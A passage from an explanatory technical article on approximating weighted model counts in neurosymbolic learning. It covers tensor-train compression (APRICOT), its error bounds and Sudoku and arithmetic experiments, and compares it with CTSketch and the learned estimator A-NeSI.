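A third way to stay within memory is to keep every clause in the calculation and compress the intermediate results. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* does this with tensor trains. A tensor train stores a table with one entry per world as a chain of small matrices, with two or more matrices for each variable, one per value. To look up a world, the program picks the matrix for each variable's value and multiplies them all:

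T(x₁, …, xₙ) = M₁(x₁) · M₂(x₂) ⋯ Mₙ(xₙ)

The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the result is a number. For a constraint, it is 1 if the world is permitted and 0 otherwise.

For the 40 machine parts in a row, where neighbours can't both be faulty, a 2 × 2 matrix for each value of a part is enough, because the only information passed along the chain is whether the previous part is faulty. The program computes the weighted count by replacing each part's two matrices with their weighted sum and multiplying the 40 results. With every weight set to 1, each inner matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the product is 267,914,296, the number of satisfying worlds.

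Two tensor trains with the same variable order can be multiplied exactly, but the side lengths of their matrices multiply too. If each has 10 × 10 matrices, the product has 100 × 100 matrices, and after a few more rules the tensor train no longer fits in memory. The paper's method, APRICOT, shrinks the matrices after a multiplication. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by size, and drops the smallest ones. With a maximum side length of 500, a tensor train for the 9 × 9 Sudoku has at most about 180 million numbers, compared with 2 × 10^77 entries in the full table. Dropping components means that the table entries it represents are no longer exactly 0 or 1 and can be slightly negative.

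The total error has a simple bound. Let ε be the square root of the sum of squared errors over all worlds, and let P(ω) be the network's probability for world ω. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|estimate − WMC| ≤ ε · √(Σ_ω P(ω)²) ≤ ε.

If each of N rules has a small error ε before they are multiplied exactly, the total error is at most about Nε. Each compression then adds its own error. The independence approximation has no such bound.

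For large constraints, the bound is too loose to certify a useful answer. If all 9^81 fillings of a Sudoku grid are equally likely, guaranteeing a relative error of at most 10 percent requires ε to be about 10^−18, which is beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The evidence that the method is accurate on such problems therefore comes from experiments.

On the 4 × 4 Sudoku, tensor trains recover the count of 288 almost exactly. On the 6 × 6 board, accuracy depends on the order of multiplication and on the size limit. In these tests, APRICOT reduced 216 rules to five groups and then treated the groups as independent.

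| Order of multiplication | Maximum side length | Compilation time | Estimate wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with most shared variables first | 50 | 5.1 s | about 93 |
| Rules with most shared variables first | 500 | 42.4 s | about 20 |
| Random | 500 | 94.7 s | about 2,600 |

Multiplying closely related rules first was faster and more accurate, and it mattered more than the size limit. Semantic strengthening follows the same principle. Using exact SDD circuits for groups of rules and treating the groups as independent gave an estimated count close to zero.

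A compressed constraint can be inaccurate even when its count is nearly right. On the 9 × 9 board, some heavily compressed chains gave nearly the right number of boards because their errors cancelled out in the total, but they couldn't reliably tell 1,000 valid boards from 1,000 invalid ones.

CTSketch, a 2025 method by Choi, Solko-Breslin, Alur and Wong, also uses tensor trains but compresses each part of a program separately and never multiplies them. This works for programs shaped like a tree. To add four digits, for example, it can add the first two, the last two, and then the two sums. No digit appears in more than one part, so treating the parts separately adds no error beyond the compression. In Sudoku, every cell appears in many rules, so CTSketch makes the independence approximation.

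### When a crude approximation is enough

More accurate counts don't always lead to better training. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* compares the independence approximation, exact SDDs and APRICOT on six tasks. On two Sudoku tasks with images of digits, and on one that asks whether all objects in a scene are different, every method that could run the task identified about 99 percent of the individual digits or objects correctly. The independence approximation trained models as well as the others did, although its counts can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

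The independence approximation did much worse on addition, multiplication and counting the different objects in a scene. The paper suggests that the extra variables in these tasks are responsible. In the addition task, for example, neighbouring columns share a carry, but the approximation lets it be 1 in one column and 0 in the next. If a digit of the sum is 6 and the incoming carry is unknown, 20 of the 100 pairs of digits are possible in that column. Once the columns to the right determine the carry, only 10 remain. Exact inference and APRICOT can use that information, but the independence approximation treats the carry as unknown throughout. Sudoku's rules compare cells directly, so there are no hidden variables to which different rules could assign different values.

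APRICOT matched exact compilation where that was possible and still worked on larger problems, but three of its ten training runs failed to converge on the task of counting different objects among 16. On arithmetic, nearly half of the runs with the independence approximation failed.

### Training a network to estimate the count

A-NeSI, by van Krieken and colleagues, replaces the calculation with another neural network. For addition, the program draws random digit probabilities, uses them to draw digits, and adds the digits up. Each draw provides a training example without human labeling. One network learns from these examples to predict the probability of a sum from the digit probabilities. A second network learns to predict which digits best explain a given sum. An optional check removes digits that can't lead to the right sum.

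Each query is then a pass through a network, which takes polynomial time even when exact counting doesn't. Valentin and colleagues compared this approach with their own methods on addition.

| Method | Four digits: accuracy | Time per example | Eight digits: accuracy | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 83% | 6.1 s | timeout | timeout |
| ApproxDPNL, time limit | 83% | 0.27 s | 72% | 1.9 s |
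| A-NeSI with explanation network | 66% | 0.027 s | 70% | 0.035 s |

On eight digits, A-NeSI was more than 50 times as fast as ApproxDPNL at similar average accuracy. Its accuracy also varied much less across runs, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points compared with 26 for ApproxDPNL. The four-digit comparison used a short training schedule that favours exact methods. Van Krieken and colleagues reported that A-NeSI reached about 93 percent accuracy on four digits after 100 passes over the data.

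A-NeSI gives no bounds on its error, so a user can't tell how far off a single answer is. The random probabilities in its training examples must also be drawn from a suitable distribution, and *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls this requirement a significant limitation. The digit classifier's probabilities change from nearly uniform to nearly certain as it learns, and A-NeSI's estimates may be poor wherever the training examples don't resemble those probabilities. Marra and colleagues advise checking the quality of such approximations for each task and distribution.
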